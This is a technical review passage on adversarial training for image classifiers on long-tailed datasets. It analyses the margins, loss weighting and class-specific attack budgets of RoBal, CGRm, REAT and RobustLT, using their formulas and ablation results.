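A margin in the loss trains the classifier to score the correct class higher than the others by some amount, rather than just higher. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, give a simple bound that explains why this should help under attack. If the weight vectors have length 1 and no attack within the budget can move the feature vector by more than D, then each logit changes by at most D and the difference between two logits by at most 2D. Such an attack therefore can't change the prediction for an image whose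 correct logit exceeds every other logit by more than 2D. The bound doesn't establish that a margin achieved on training images carries over to test images, which is doubtful for a class with only 100 examples.

RoBal's training loss combines the cosine classifier with two quantities that depend on class size:

```
loss = −log [ e_y / (e_y + Σ_(i≠y) exp(s·cos θ_i + b_i)) ]

e_y = exp( s·(cos θ_y − m_y) + b_y )
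b_i = τ_b · ln n_i
m_y = (τ_m/s) · ln(n_y/n_min) + m_0
```

The offsets b_i are those of balanced softmax, with strength τ_b. They give frequent classes a negative margin, and Wu and colleagues added m_y to compensate, since it grows with the size of the correct class. Altogether, the margin of the correct class y against another class i is

```
m_yi = (τ_b/s) · ln(n_i/n_y) + (τ_m/s) · ln(n_y/n_min) + m_0
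```

The first term depends on the pair of classes, the second depends only on the correct class, and the third is the same for all classes. With two classes, the loss equals ln 2 when the correct class's cosine exceeds the other class's by exactly m_yi. Ordinary cross-entropy gives this value when the two logits are equal.

For CIFAR-10-LT, the settings are s = 10, m_0 = 0.1, τ_b = 1.5 and τ_m = 0.3. For the largest class (aeroplanes, 5,000 images) and the smallest (trucks, 100 images), ln 50 is 3.91 and the margins are:

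| Term | Truck image, against "aeroplane" | Aeroplane image, against "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | +0.59 | −0.59 |
| Correct class | 0 | +0.12 |
| Uniform | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Total | +0.69 | −0.37 |

The cosine for "truck" must lead by 0.69 on a truck image, while on an aeroplane image the correct cosine can trail by 0.37 at the same loss. The compensation reduces the negative margin but does not remove it. Removing it would require lowering τ_b − τ_m to about 0.26, but the paper recommends 1.2 because smaller values correct too little for class frequency.

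Rearranging the formula shows what the compensation does when that difference stays fixed, as it does in their tuning:

```
m_yi = ((τ_b − τ_m)/s) · ln(n_i/n_y) + (τ_m/s) · ln(n_i/n_min) + m_0
```

The second term now depends on the competing class. Raising τ_m from 0 to 0.6 leaves the aeroplane's margin against "truck" at −0.37 and raises the truck's margin against "aeroplane" from 0.57 to 0.80. The term therefore requires a larger lead over frequent competitors, whatever the correct class is. It compensates for the head classes' negative margins against the smallest class only if τ_b stays fixed while τ_m rises.

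### Boundary adjustment and the consistency penalty

At prediction time, RoBal can subtract a frequency term from the scaled cosines:

```
predict  argmax_i [ s · cos θ_i − τ_p · ln(n_i/N) ]
```

With τ_p = 1.5, the classifier can predict "truck" even when the cosine for "truck" is up to 0.59 lower than the cosine for "aeroplane". This adjustment serves the same purpose as the offsets in the training loss, and Wu and colleagues measured how well one can replace the other. In the following results, m_0 is 0.1 and τ_m is 0, so τ_b alone controls the correction in training.

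| τ_b in training | Clean, unadjusted | Clean, adjusted | AutoAttack, unadjusted | AutoAttack, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.17% | 75.51% | 29.13% | 31.24% |
| 0.5 | 68.58% | 75.77% | 30.55% | 30.94% |
| 1.0 | 73.93% | 75.42% | 31.52% | 31.61% |
| 1.5 | 74.67% | 74.67% | 30.95% | 30.95% |

The unadjusted figures in the first row come from the same setting elsewhere in the paper, because the published row appears to repeat the results for m_0 = 0 by mistake. Adjustment adds 12.34 points of clean accuracy when training includes no correction and nothing when τ_b is 1.5. The two corrections are therefore alternatives, as they were for the linear classifier.

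The last part of RoBal penalises the difference between the network's predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image, as in TRADES. Unlike TRADES, RoBal applies its main loss to the attacked image instead of the clean one, and its attack maximises the ordinary cross-entropy of the cosine outputs, without any margins. The penalty has weight 6 on CIFAR-10-LT and 3 on CIFAR-100-LT.

In the same experiments, the uniform margin m_0, which ignores class size, seems to have contributed more to robustness than the class-dependent margin, which τ_m controls. With boundary adjustment, raising m_0 from 0 to 0.2 increased AutoAttack accuracy from 30.46% to 32.04% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.15 points, while 0.3 was worse on both measures. Raising τ_m from 0 to 0.3, with τ_b − τ_m held at 1.2, increased AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.25 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.57 points.

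The full method reached 74.51% clean accuracy and 32.04% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10-LT, compared with 74.46% and 30.55% for balanced softmax with a linear classifier. Together, the additional parts therefore added about 1.5 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100-LT, RoBal matched the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES (18.69% and 18.68%), and its clean accuracy was 6.67 points higher.

RoBal's advantage over standard adversarial training also depends on the imbalance ratio (IR). On CIFAR-10-LT, the gain in clean accuracy shrank from 11.35 points at an IR of 100 to 1.75 at an IR of 10, as expected if the method mainly removes a bias. The gain under AutoAttack did not follow this pattern and was 3.00 points at an IR of 100, 5.56 at 20 and 3.39 at 10. RoBal also helped in preliminary tests on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed dataset with 1,000 classes. With a perturbation budget of 4/255 and single-step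 training, clean accuracy rose from 21.94% to 25.88% and PGD accuracy from 9.45% to 11.87%.

### Which parts of RoBal matter

Yue and colleagues added RoBal's parts to standard adversarial training one after another, using RoBal's own training settings. They began with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch | GPU memory (MiB) |
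|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 54.91% | 28.05% | 26.75% | 21.36 | 946 |
| + balanced softmax | 70.21% | 31.91% | 29.48% | 21.00 | 946 |
| + cosine classifier | 71.99% | 34.73% | 28.43% | 22.39 | 946 |
| + consistency penalty | 69.31% | 34.87% | 28.64% | 38.91 | 1,722 |
| + class-aware margin (full RoBal) | 70.34% | 35.93% | 29.54% | 39.03 | 1,722 |

Balanced softmax accounts for 2.73 of the 2.79 points that RoBal gains under AutoAttack. The cosine classifier raises accuracy under PGD but lowers it under AutoAttack, and RoBal's last two parts recover that loss. Nearly all the additional time and memory come from the consistency penalty, which requires predictions on clean images as well as attacked ones. Yue and colleagues conclude that balanced softmax alone should replace RoBal.

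Each figure appears to come from a single run. In a separate test with different settings, five runs of adversarial training with balanced softmax had a standard deviation of 0.45 points under AutoAttack. If that holds here, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.64 points. The gain from balanced softmax is more than four times that, while the 0.06-point difference between balanced softmax and full RoBal is negligible. The 1.05-point loss from the cosine classifier would be hard to distinguish from chance on this evidence alone.

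The same ablation on a second network and a second dataset is a better guide. These are the AutoAttack accuracies:

| Training | CIFAR-10-LT, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100-LT, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100-LT, WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 27.66% | 13.91% | 16.27% |
| + balanced softmax | 30.21% | 16.35% | 17.84% |
| + cosine classifier | 29.22% | 13.14% | 15.09% |
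| + consistency penalty | 30.05% | 12.87% | 14.43% |
| + class-aware margin (full RoBal) | 30.49% | 16.42% | 17.90% |

Full RoBal is within 0.3 points of balanced softmax in every setting, and the cosine classifier hurts in every setting. On CIFAR-100-LT, however, adding the class-aware margin to the cosine classifier gains about 3.5 points, so the margin is not redundant there. The gain is surprisingly large because, according to the listed settings, only τ_m changes, from 0 to 0.3, which at an IR of 10 alters the difference between two logits by at most 0.3 · ln 10, or 0.69. An unlisted change in the settings might have contributed.

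The ablation does not fully isolate each part. The row that adds the cosine classifier also adds the uniform margin, which is set to 0.3 on CIFAR-100-LT, a value that had already proved too large on CIFAR-10-LT. The next row adds the penalty and also raises τ_b from 1 to 1.5. No row adds the margins to a linear classifier, so they might work better without the cosine classifier. The figures are also averages over all classes, so they would not show whether a part raised accuracy on tail classes while lowering it on head classes.

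Results for RoBal on other datasets and with other settings are mixed. On Tiny-ImageNet-LT, Yue and colleagues measured 8.98% accuracy under AutoAttack for RoBal, below both standard adversarial training (11.37%) and balanced softmax (11.83%). Zhao and colleagues also found RoBal worse than balanced softmax on that dataset, but better on CIFAR-10-LT with a WideResNet-28-10 (32.29% against 29.64%). The training settings could explain much of this disagreement. When Yue and colleagues tuned RoBal as they had tuned balanced softmax, its accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT rose from 29.54% to 31.61%, close to the 31.78% for balanced softmax.

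On this evidence, balanced softmax is a better default than RoBal because it needs about half the compute and rarely does much worse. The experiments show only that RoBal's combination of parts does not reliably improve average robustness, not that margins are useless.

### Equal lengths and equal angles

A network can also learn its weight vectors under a penalty for unequal lengths and angles, instead of normalising them. Xian and colleagues push the vectors towards a simplex equiangular tight frame, in which all vectors have the same length and every pair is separated by the same angle, which is as wide as possible. For ten classes, this angle is about 96 degrees (a cosine of −1/9).

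Their theorem states that a large minimum angle between weight vectors guarantees a robust prediction for every image. This cannot be right as stated, because an image whose features lie halfway between two weight vectors has no margin, however far apart the vectors are. The guarantee would also require each image's features to lie close to the weight vector of its own class, which is difficult to achieve for tail classes with few images.

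The experimental evidence is more encouraging. On CIFAR-100-LT at an IR of 100, the penalty alone raised AutoAttack accuracy from 25.90% to 28.60% overall and from 12.10% to 14.90% on tail classes. These results are not comparable with those from other papers because the baselines differ too much. For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 100, Xian and colleagues report 45.2% under AutoAttack, while Wu and colleagues report 25.97%. Xian and colleagues also give different values for overall accuracy and average per-class accuracy, which are identical on a balanced test set, so their overall figures probably come from an imbalanced one. The per-class average, which avoids this problem, rose from 17.30% to 21.80% under AutoAttack.

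### Margins from measured confusion

RoBal sets its margins from class sizes before training starts. If trucks look like cars and not like ships, a useful margin would separate trucks from cars in particular, and class sizes contain no information about resemblance. Confusion-geometry rebalancing (CGRm), the August 2026 method of Zhao and colleagues, instead sets margins from the errors that the network makes under attack. (Their paper describes RoBal as already doing this, but RoBal's formulas contain only class sizes.)

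The class weights described earlier come from a table of these errors, which CGRm updates every ten epochs. If a_c is the robust accuracy of class c, its score s_c and its weight w_c are

```
s_c = [ max(ā − a_c, 0) + (1 − a_c) ] / average over classes of the same sum
w_c = (1 + s_c) / average over classes of (1 + s_j)
```

Here ā is the mean robust accuracy. The second summand is one minus the class's robust accuracy, although the paper presents it as a separate signal, the rate at which attacked images are assigned to another class. The weights therefore depend on how often a class's images are misclassified under attack, but not on which classes they are mistaken for.

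The factor β_c, which balances clean against robust accuracy for each class, uses nearly the same formula as w_c. Because the scores average 1, w_c and β_c/β are equal until a cap on one of them applies. When CGRm builds on TRADES, the loss multiplies w_c by β_c, which roughly squares the weighting. For example, if two classes have robust accuracies of 80% and 20%, their values of w_c are 0.65 and 1.35, and the products of w_c and β_c/β are 0.43 and 1.81.

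The direction of the errors enters through a separate matrix:

```
G_ij = P_ij · √(n_j/n_max) · 1/|c_i − c_j|
```

P_ij is the share of attacked images from class i that the network assigns to class j. The square root gives priority to errors that end in frequent classes. The last factor is larger when the average features of the two classes under attack, c_i and c_j, lie close together after normalisation. If the network mistook attacked trucks equally often for cars (3,237 images) and ships (154 images), and both were equally close, the entry for cars would be 4.6 times as large. CGRm keeps the three largest entries for each class, rescales them to average 1 and smooths them over time. It then adds a penalty for each attacked image of class y:

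```
λ_m · w_y · Σ_j G_yj · max(0, m − z_y + z_j)
```

The penalty for a selected class j disappears once the correct logit exceeds the logit for j by m. Unlike RoBal's margins, this margin applies to at most three competing classes for each class, and those competing classes can change during training. It also applies to ordinary logits, so a network could partly satisfy it by lengthening its weight and feature vectors without changing any angle between them.

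The full objective adds balanced softmax on clean images, and the attacks use the class-dependent perturbation budgets from Zhang and colleagues' *Taming the Long Tail*. Zhao and colleagues tested the parts by removing them when training a ResNet with the TRADES version on CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50. In this ablation, robust accuracy means accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, and "tail" means the eight smallest of the ten classes, including the bird class, which has 2,096 training images. The figures for the two largest classes can be calculated from the other two columns.

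| Version | PGD, all classes | PGD, eight smallest | PGD, two largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without balanced softmax | 32.38% | 20.49% | 79.9% |
| Balanced softmax only | 32.96% | 22.31% | 75.6% |
| Without class weights w | 34.78% | 25.04% | 73.7% |
| Without class factors β | 34.47% | 24.96% | 72.5% |
| Without margins | 35.41% | 24.61% | 78.6% |
| Full CGRm | 34.92% | 27.06% | 66.4% |

Adding balanced softmax when everything else is already in place produces the largest rise in tail accuracy, from 20.49% to 27.06%. Adding the confusion-based parts to balanced softmax produces a smaller rise of 4.75 points, from 22.31% to 27.06%. Removing w has almost the same effect as removing β, which is unsurprising because the two are nearly equal.

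The margins raise tail accuracy by 2.45 points and lower the overall average by 0.49. The two largest classes lose about 12 points, but their clean accuracy falls by only about one point, so the margins make images of frequent classes easier to attack without causing many more of them to be misclassified before an attack. Someone concerned with the weakest classes might accept that trade-off, but the paper defines the tail too broadly to show how much the smallest class gains.

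Zhao and colleagues report no ablation under AutoAttack, so it is uncertain whether the 2.45 points would hold under this stronger test. They do report AutoAttack results for the whole method with a WideResNet-28-10. On CIFAR-10-LT, the TRADES version reached 32.24% overall and 22.65% on the tail, no better than their own RoBal results of 32.29% and 24.53%. The version built on standard adversarial training was slightly better than RoBal, at 33.01% and 25.09%. The gain was clearest with AWP, which also perturbs the network's weights. CGRm raised its overall accuracy from 29.15% to 37.37% and its tail accuracy from 14.78% to 30.55%.

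## Changing the training attack class by class

The remedies so far mainly change how a network learns from adversarial examples, but one can also change the attack that produces them. Each training attack targets the current network, so a network biased towards frequent classes generates biased training data for itself.

PGD tends to push images towards classes to which the network already assigns high probability, so it moves most trucks towards cars and other frequent classes. The resulting adversarial examples add little variety to a class that has few images. The network then learns that class poorly and keeps its bias, which shapes the next round of attacks.

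In *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, Li, Xu and Zhang (2023) recorded how a ResNet-18 classified the images attacked during its own training. On balanced CIFAR-10, its predictions were spread evenly over the ten classes. On CIFAR-10-LT, most were head classes, although head classes also supply most of the images. In plots by Zhang and colleagues, who proposed RobustLT, attacked tail images covered a narrower region when the network was more biased. Both observations fit the feedback loop, but neither measures how much harm it does. Generating the attacks with a separate, balanced network would be a more direct test.

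### REAT's attack weights

Li and colleagues call their method REAT, for re-balancing adversarial training. Its first part puts class weights into the attack's loss. The weights come from the effective-number formula, but n_i now counts adversarial examples instead of training images:

```
N_i = number of training images in class i
n_i = number of attacked images that the network assigned to class i in the last epoch
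β_i = 1 − 1/N_i
E_i = (1 − β_i^n_i) / (1 − β_i)
w_i = C · (1/E_i) / Σ_j (1/E_j)

attack loss for an image of class y  =  −w_y · log p_y
```

In the first epoch, n_i equals N_i. Suppose "aeroplane" has 5,000 training images and "truck" has 100, and in a later epoch the network assigns 6,000 attacked images to "aeroplane" and 20 to "truck". The effective numbers are then about 3,494 and 18, so "truck" gets about 190 times the weight of "aeroplane". The weights are meant to make the attack produce more adversarial examples that the network classifies as tail classes.

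It is hard to see how the published formula could do this. As with ordinary reweighting, a positive weight on an image's loss does not affect PGD, so the attack should be the same with or without weights, apart from small interactions between images through batch normalisation. Even in an attack that used the size of the gradient, a larger weight on trucks would push truck images harder out of the truck class without pushing images of other classes into it.

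In Li and colleagues' plots, the weights do make the adversarial examples of tail classes change more from one epoch to the next. They also report five times as many attacked images in the tail classes when they combine the weights with a loss for long-tailed data, although such a loss raises that number by itself. Their code may apply the weights in a way that the formula does not capture.

The theory behind REAT also has a problem. Li and colleagues assume that larger classes have lower error, and claim that the robust error on long-tailed data is at least as large as an average that counts all classes equally. Under their assumption, the inequality goes the other way. For example, if one class makes up 90% of the data and has 10% error, and the other makes up 10% and has 90% error, the error on the data is 18%, while the equal average is 50%.

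### The feature penalty and the ablation

The second part of REAT, a penalty called TAIL, acts on the weight update. It applies a softmax to each image's feature vector, so that features become comparable across images, and then compares each tail image i in the batch with every image j:

```
TAIL = average over tail images i, and over all images j in the batch, of
       s_ij · (ω_i + ω_j) · KL(f_j ‖ f_i)

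s_ij = +1 if i and j belong to the same class, −1 otherwise
ω_i  = √(N / N_i)
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the two feature distributions become more different, and N is the size of the training set. Minimising TAIL pulls images of the same tail class together and pushes all other classes away from them, which should widen the region that tail classes occupy. For CIFAR-10-LT, the tail is the four smallest classes. At an IR of 50, a truck–aeroplane pair has a weight of 13.5 and a truck–ship pair 21.4, so the penalty separates rare classes from each other most strongly. A batch of 128 images contains 0.9 trucks on average, so, as with SRAT, there is often no second truck to pull the first one towards.

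The ablation uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50. Every row uses balanced softmax as the loss for the weight update. The figures are means over three runs, with standard errors in brackets.

| Attack loss | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 66.99% (0.17) | 35.23% (0.45) | 31.15% (0.49) |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 66.82% (0.40) | 35.80% (0.05) | 31.40% (0.31) |
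| Original effective-number weights | 66.53% (0.91) | 35.26% (0.14) | 31.05% (0.13) |
| Balanced softmax | 67.98% (0.09) | 34.65% (0.30) | 31.36% (0.40) |
| REAT weights | 67.46% (0.65) | 35.59% (0.18) | 31.68% (0.33) |
| REAT weights and TAIL | 67.33% (0.45) | 36.20% (0.06) | 32.08% (0.12) |

Without TAIL, the three sets of weights change AutoAttack accuracy by −0.10 to +0.53 points, all within about one standard error of zero, as expected if the weights do nothing. Full REAT gains 0.93 points, a little under two standard errors. No row uses TAIL without the weights, so TAIL may account for the whole gain. With three other losses (focal loss, effective-number weighting and LDAM), full REAT gains between 0.17 and 0.43 points.

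### How much of the gap REAT closes

Li and colleagues also trained networks on small balanced sets, the same control that Wu and colleagues used. They treat the results as an upper limit for methods that correct imbalance. These are the AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10-LT:

| Imbalance ratio | Balanced softmax | RoBal | REAT | Small balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.81% | 39.30% | 39.25% | 41.50% |
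| 20 | 36.18% | 36.17% | 36.53% | 40.01% |
| 50 | 31.15% | 31.14% | 32.08% | 37.75% |
| 100 | 28.60% | 28.64% | 28.90% | 37.24% |

At an IR of 50, REAT closes 0.93 points of the 6.60-point gap between balanced softmax and the small balanced set. At an IR of 100, it closes 0.30 points of an 8.64-point gap. No change to the attack is likely to close the whole gap, because the balanced sets contain far more images of the tail classes. Li and colleagues also conclude that the tail classes have too few images for high robustness.

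Li and colleagues showed that RoBal's lead over REAT under 20-step PGD at an imbalance ratio of 50 comes from the weak gradients of RoBal's cosine classifier. RoBal's accuracy was 38.46% and REAT's was 36.20%, but RoBal's fell to 33.54% when they multiplied its logits by 10 while generating the attack.

REAT adds between 12% and 42% to the time per epoch, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50, an epoch took 54 seconds, compared with 46 for balanced softmax and 50 for RoBal.

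### RobustLT's bound on robust risk

RobustLT changes the size of the perturbation instead of the attack's loss. Zhang and colleagues motivate this change with an upper bound on the final network's robust risk, which is its expected loss under attack.

At step t, adversarial training fits a new network h_t to attacks on the previous network, h_(t−1). The test uses attacks on the final network, h_T. If attacks on h_t differ little from attacks on h_(t−1), then a low loss on the old attacks implies a low loss on the new ones. Adding up these differences over the remaining steps, and assuming that no update raises the loss on the attacks it trains on, gives

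```
robust risk of h_T  ≤  (1/T) Σ_t r_t · L_t  +  (1/T) Σ_t S_t · D_t

L_t = loss of h_t on attacks against h_(t−1)
D_t = penalty for the shift between attacks on h_(t−1) and attacks on h_t
r_t ≥ 0, with r_1 + … + r_T = T;      S_t = r_1 + … + r_t
```

D_t grows with the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of attacked images, which measures how far images must move to turn one set into the other. (The published exponent contains a slip, because raising a c-th power to the power q gives the exponent cq, not c + q. The bound survives with a corrected exponent.)

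A third term appears when the training data are long-tailed and the test data balanced. It is the skew of the training objective:

```
balanced risk − training risk  =  Σ_(i≥2) (1/C − P_i) · (risk of class i − risk of class 1)
```

P_i is the share of class i in the training data, and class 1 is the largest. In the earlier worked example with a ratio of 50, the robust classifier had 1.9% error on the training mixture and 49% on balanced data, a skew of 47 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute poor robustness on long-tailed data to the skewed objective and the shifts between successive sets of attacks.

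The bound supports the first diagnosis better than the second. It holds for any choice of r_t, including one that puts all the weight on the last step. With that choice, every S_t before the last is zero and the shift term reduces to D_T. The bound then no longer includes the shifts early in training that RobustLT is meant to reduce.

### A two-class model with a budget for each class

The next step is a model in which perturbation size can cancel the skew. The head class (+1) is K times as common as the tail class (−1), and the classifier is linear:

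```
d₁ robust features:       normal with mean y·μ₁ and variance σ²
d₂ non-robust features:   normal with mean y·μ₂ and variance σ²,   0 < μ₂ < μ₁
prediction:               sign(w·x + b),   w_i ≥ 0,   w of length 1
```

The test budget ε lies between μ₂ and μ₁, so an attack can reverse the mean of a non-robust feature but not that of a robust one. During training, each class y has its own budget ε_y.

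By Theorem 4.1, if both training budgets lie between μ₂ and μ₁, the network shifts its weights from non-robust to robust features and its robust risk does not rise. After such an attack, a non-robust feature points on average to the wrong class, so any weight on it hurts robustness. The theorem also includes the stronger claim that no robust feature ever loses weight, but its proof changes one weight at a time without accounting for the fixed length of w.

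Theorem 4.3 concerns balance. The tail has the higher risk exactly when b is positive, so Zhang and colleagues look for budgets that make b = 0 the best choice. Project the attacked images onto w, and measure distances in standard deviations. The head's centre is then at a and the tail's at −c:

```
a = |w|₁ · (A − ε_head) / σ        c = |w|₁ · (A − ε_tail) / σ
```

Here |w|₁ is the sum of the weights and A is the average of μ₁ and μ₂, weighted by how much the classifier relies on each kind of feature. Setting the two frequency-weighted densities equal, as in the earlier two-class model, gives the best boundary:

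```
boundary = (a − c)/2 − ln K / (a + c)
```

The boundary lies at the midpoint of the two attacked centres, shifted towards the tail by ln K divided by the distance between them. It is zero when a² − c² = 2 ln K, which is the theorem's condition:

```
ε_tail = A − √( (A − ε_head)² − 2σ² · ln K / |w|₁² )
```

### A one-dimensional example

In an example with a single feature, each class has variance 1, the head has mean 3 and the tail has mean −3, and the head is ten times as common. The training attack's budget stays at 1 for the head and grows for the tail. The test attack has a budget of 1 for both classes, so it shifts their means to 2 and −2.

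| Tail's training budget | Boundary | Tail error under test attack | Head error under test attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.58 | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | −0.41 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| 2 | −0.27 | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | −0.15 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 4 | −0.80 | 11.6% | 0.3% |

A larger budget moves the tail's attacked training images towards the head, and the midpoint moves with them. This shifts the boundary away from the tail, so rare test images lie farther from the boundary. But the classes also overlap more in training, so the classifier relies more on class frequency. At a budget of 4, the second effect is stronger, and the tail does worse than with equal budgets.

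By the formula, enlarging the tail's budget helps the tail only while the attacked centres are more than √(2 ln K) standard deviations apart, which is 2.15 for K = 10 and 2.80 for K = 50. If they are closer than that, it hurts the tail. In the worked example from the second section, they were only 1.41 apart at a ratio of 50, so any increase in the tail's budget would have hurt the tail. Reducing the head's budget always moves the boundary in the right direction.

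Theorem 4.3 requires even better separation. The head's centre alone must lie more than √(2 ln K) from zero, so at K = 50 a balanced boundary would misclassify fewer than 0.26% of the head's training attacks. Adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-LT are far from this well separated. Theorem 4.4 states that budgets satisfying both earlier theorems always exist, but the interval it gives for the head's budget is empty when K is large enough.

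### RobustLT's two rules

RobustLT turns the model into two rules that work with any adversarial training method. Class-wise perturbation balancing sets a maximum budget for each class before training, and adversarial iteration weighting raises the budgets gradually from zero:

```
before training, for each class y:
    K_y = n_max / n_y
    ε_y = (1 − α)·ε + α·ε · √(ln K_y) / Σ_c (n_c/N)·√(ln K_c)

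in epoch t of T:
    s = min( (t − 1)/(βT), 1 )
    attack each image of class y with budget s·ε_y and step size s·(ε_y/ε)·η
    update the network with the base method's own loss
```

Here η is the base method's step size. The denominator keeps the average budget over all training images at ε. For CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50, Zhang and colleagues use α = 0.3, which gives these budgets in units of 1/255:

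| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum budget | 5.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 12.9 |

Only the largest class has a budget below 8. The average budget is 10.3 when each class is weighted equally, so part of any improvement on a balanced test set could come from stronger training attacks alone. Zhang and colleagues do not report a control that uses a budget of 10.3 for every class.

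The square root of ln K_y comes from an upper bound on the difference between the two budgets in the two-class model. When the classes are well separated, the exact difference is closer to proportional to ln K. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the square root depends on their assumptions, and they rely only on the conclusion that rarer classes should have larger budgets.

With β = 0.8, the warm-up lasts four fifths of training before the budgets reach their maximum. On balanced data, warm-up usually lasts no more than a fifth of training and has little effect. Zhang and colleagues show that successive attacks resemble each other more during their warm-up, but this is almost automatic, because smaller perturbations keep each attacked image close to the same original.

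### Results with six base methods

Zhang and colleagues added RobustLT to standard adversarial training, AWP, RoBal, REAT, AT-BSL with data augmentation, and TAET, which trains in two stages. The table gives accuracy without and with RobustLT for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10-LT, averaged over three random versions of the training set. The tail is the eight smallest of the ten classes.

| Base method | AutoAttack, all classes, IR 50 | 20-step PGD, tail, IR 10 | 20-step PGD, tail, IR 100 |
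|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.15% → 27.49% | 24.45% → 28.14% | 10.87% → 13.73% |
| AWP | 27.50% → 27.59% | 26.08% → 27.73% | 11.74% → 13.02% |
| RoBal | 28.92% → 31.03% | 30.26% → 36.80% | 18.45% → 26.89% |
| REAT | 27.11% → 29.98% | 27.57% → 32.17% | 14.31% → 21.17% |
| AT-BSL | 34.57% → 37.49% | 39.86% → 44.43% | 26.39% → 32.28% |
| TAET | 27.88% → 29.64% | 37.55% → 39.84% | 20.28% → 24.45% |

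Every figure rises, and the gains under AutoAttack are between 1.3 and 2.9 points except for AWP, where the change is negligible. RoBal, REAT and AT-BSL already correct for class frequency, so their gains suggest that the method helps beyond that correction.

RobustLT's gains depend heavily on the network. For AT-BSL on CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50, RobustLT raised overall PGD accuracy by 4.13 points with the WideResNet, from 37.98% to 42.11%. The gain was 0.48 points with a ResNet-18, 0.64 with a ResNet-50, and 0.75 with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. Without RobustLT, the WideResNet scored slightly lower than the much smaller ResNet-18, so it had more room to improve.

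The main results on CIFAR-100-LT, at an IR of 10, seem to overstate RobustLT's benefit. RobustLT raised AT-BSL's tail accuracy under PGD by 4.55 points at this ratio, compared with 0.73 at an IR of 5 and 1.09 at an IR of 50, apparently because the AT-BSL baseline is unusually low at an IR of 10. Without RobustLT, tail accuracy falls by 6.55 points between ratios of 5 and 10 but by only 2.34 between 10 and 50. With RobustLT, it falls by 2.73 and 5.80 points, which is more plausible because the ratio first doubles and then increases fivefold. The baselines for standard adversarial training, RoBal, REAT and TAET are also unusually low at an IR of 10, which might reflect a difference in training or in the choice of epoch.

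The ablation tests AT-BSL with α between 0 and 0.6 and several values of β. Raising either improves robust accuracy up to a point, and the best results use both. Zhang and colleagues give no training times, but RobustLT adds no PGD steps, so it should add negligible training time.

### Do the budgets correct the bias?

In Theorem 4.3, the right budgets equalise both clean and robust risk. If this held in real networks, clean accuracy on the tail should rise sharply, as it does with balanced softmax. Zhao and colleagues tested RobustLT with a ResNet on CIFAR-10-LT, again counting the eight smallest classes as the tail. CFA and DAFA are methods for evening out robustness between classes on balanced data.

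| Method | Clean, all | Clean, tail | Attacked, all | Attacked, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.33% | 46.27% | 26.28% | 13.19% |
| + CFA | 57.08% | 47.23% | 29.76% | 16.31% |
| + RobustLT | 56.71% | 46.81% | 30.88% | 18.60% |
| + DAFA | 64.14% | 56.91% | 30.51% | 21.26% |
| REAT | 69.59% | 63.79% | 31.41% | 21.91% |
| Balanced softmax | 70.04% | 64.35% | 31.98% | 22.75% |

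RobustLT raised robust accuracy on tail classes by 5.41 points but raised their clean accuracy by only 0.54, while balanced softmax raised their clean accuracy by 18.08. The class-specific attack budgets seem to make the network more robust without removing much of its preference for frequent classes, so they are a poor substitute for balanced softmax but may complement it. REAT scores slightly below balanced softmax in every column.

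CFA provides another reason to doubt the explanation. It sets each class's budget to (λ + r_c)·ε, where r_c is the class's current robust accuracy. On long-tailed data, this tends to give head classes larger budgets, the opposite of RobustLT. Yet CFA also improved tail accuracy under attack, by 3.12 points. This does not prove that the direction of the budgets is irrelevant, because CFA changes other parts of training too. RobustLT's results call for the same caution because it also uses a long warm-up.

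### Training budgets and the test budget

The test attack has a budget of 8/255 for every class, regardless of the budgets used in training. Varying the training budget by class is therefore a way to tune the network, much like weighting the classes, and doesn't require assuming that attackers will perturb trucks more than aeroplanes.

This hurts the largest class, which trains at no more than 5.6/255. With AT-BSL on the WideResNet at an IR of 50, average accuracy under PGD rose from 28.60% to 35.98% on the eight smallest classes. The averages imply that it fell from 75.5% to 66.6% on the two largest. The change is still worthwhile on a balanced test set, where overall accuracy under PGD rises by about 4 points.

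Too large a budget can harm the rare classes. At α = 0.6, the smallest class would train with a budget of 17.8/255, more than twice the test budget. In the two-class model, a budget above μ₁ reverses even the robust features, and in practice Zhang and colleagues found that too large an α lowers robust accuracy. They acknowledge that larger tail budgets do not always improve clean and robust accuracy together. They use the warm-up to recover clean accuracy, but it does not always recover all of it. At an IR of 100, RobustLT lowered the clean accuracy of AT-BSL from 75.08% to 73.54%, and clean accuracy on the tail fell slightly more, from 70.62% to 68.93%.

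## Robust overfitting and data augmentation

Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, a fall in test robustness late in training. On long-tailed data, this can erase most of the robustness that balanced softmax gives the smallest classes. A network can memorise the few images these classes have, whichever attack is used in training. Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, prevents much of the decline in robustness.

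### Why small classes overfit more

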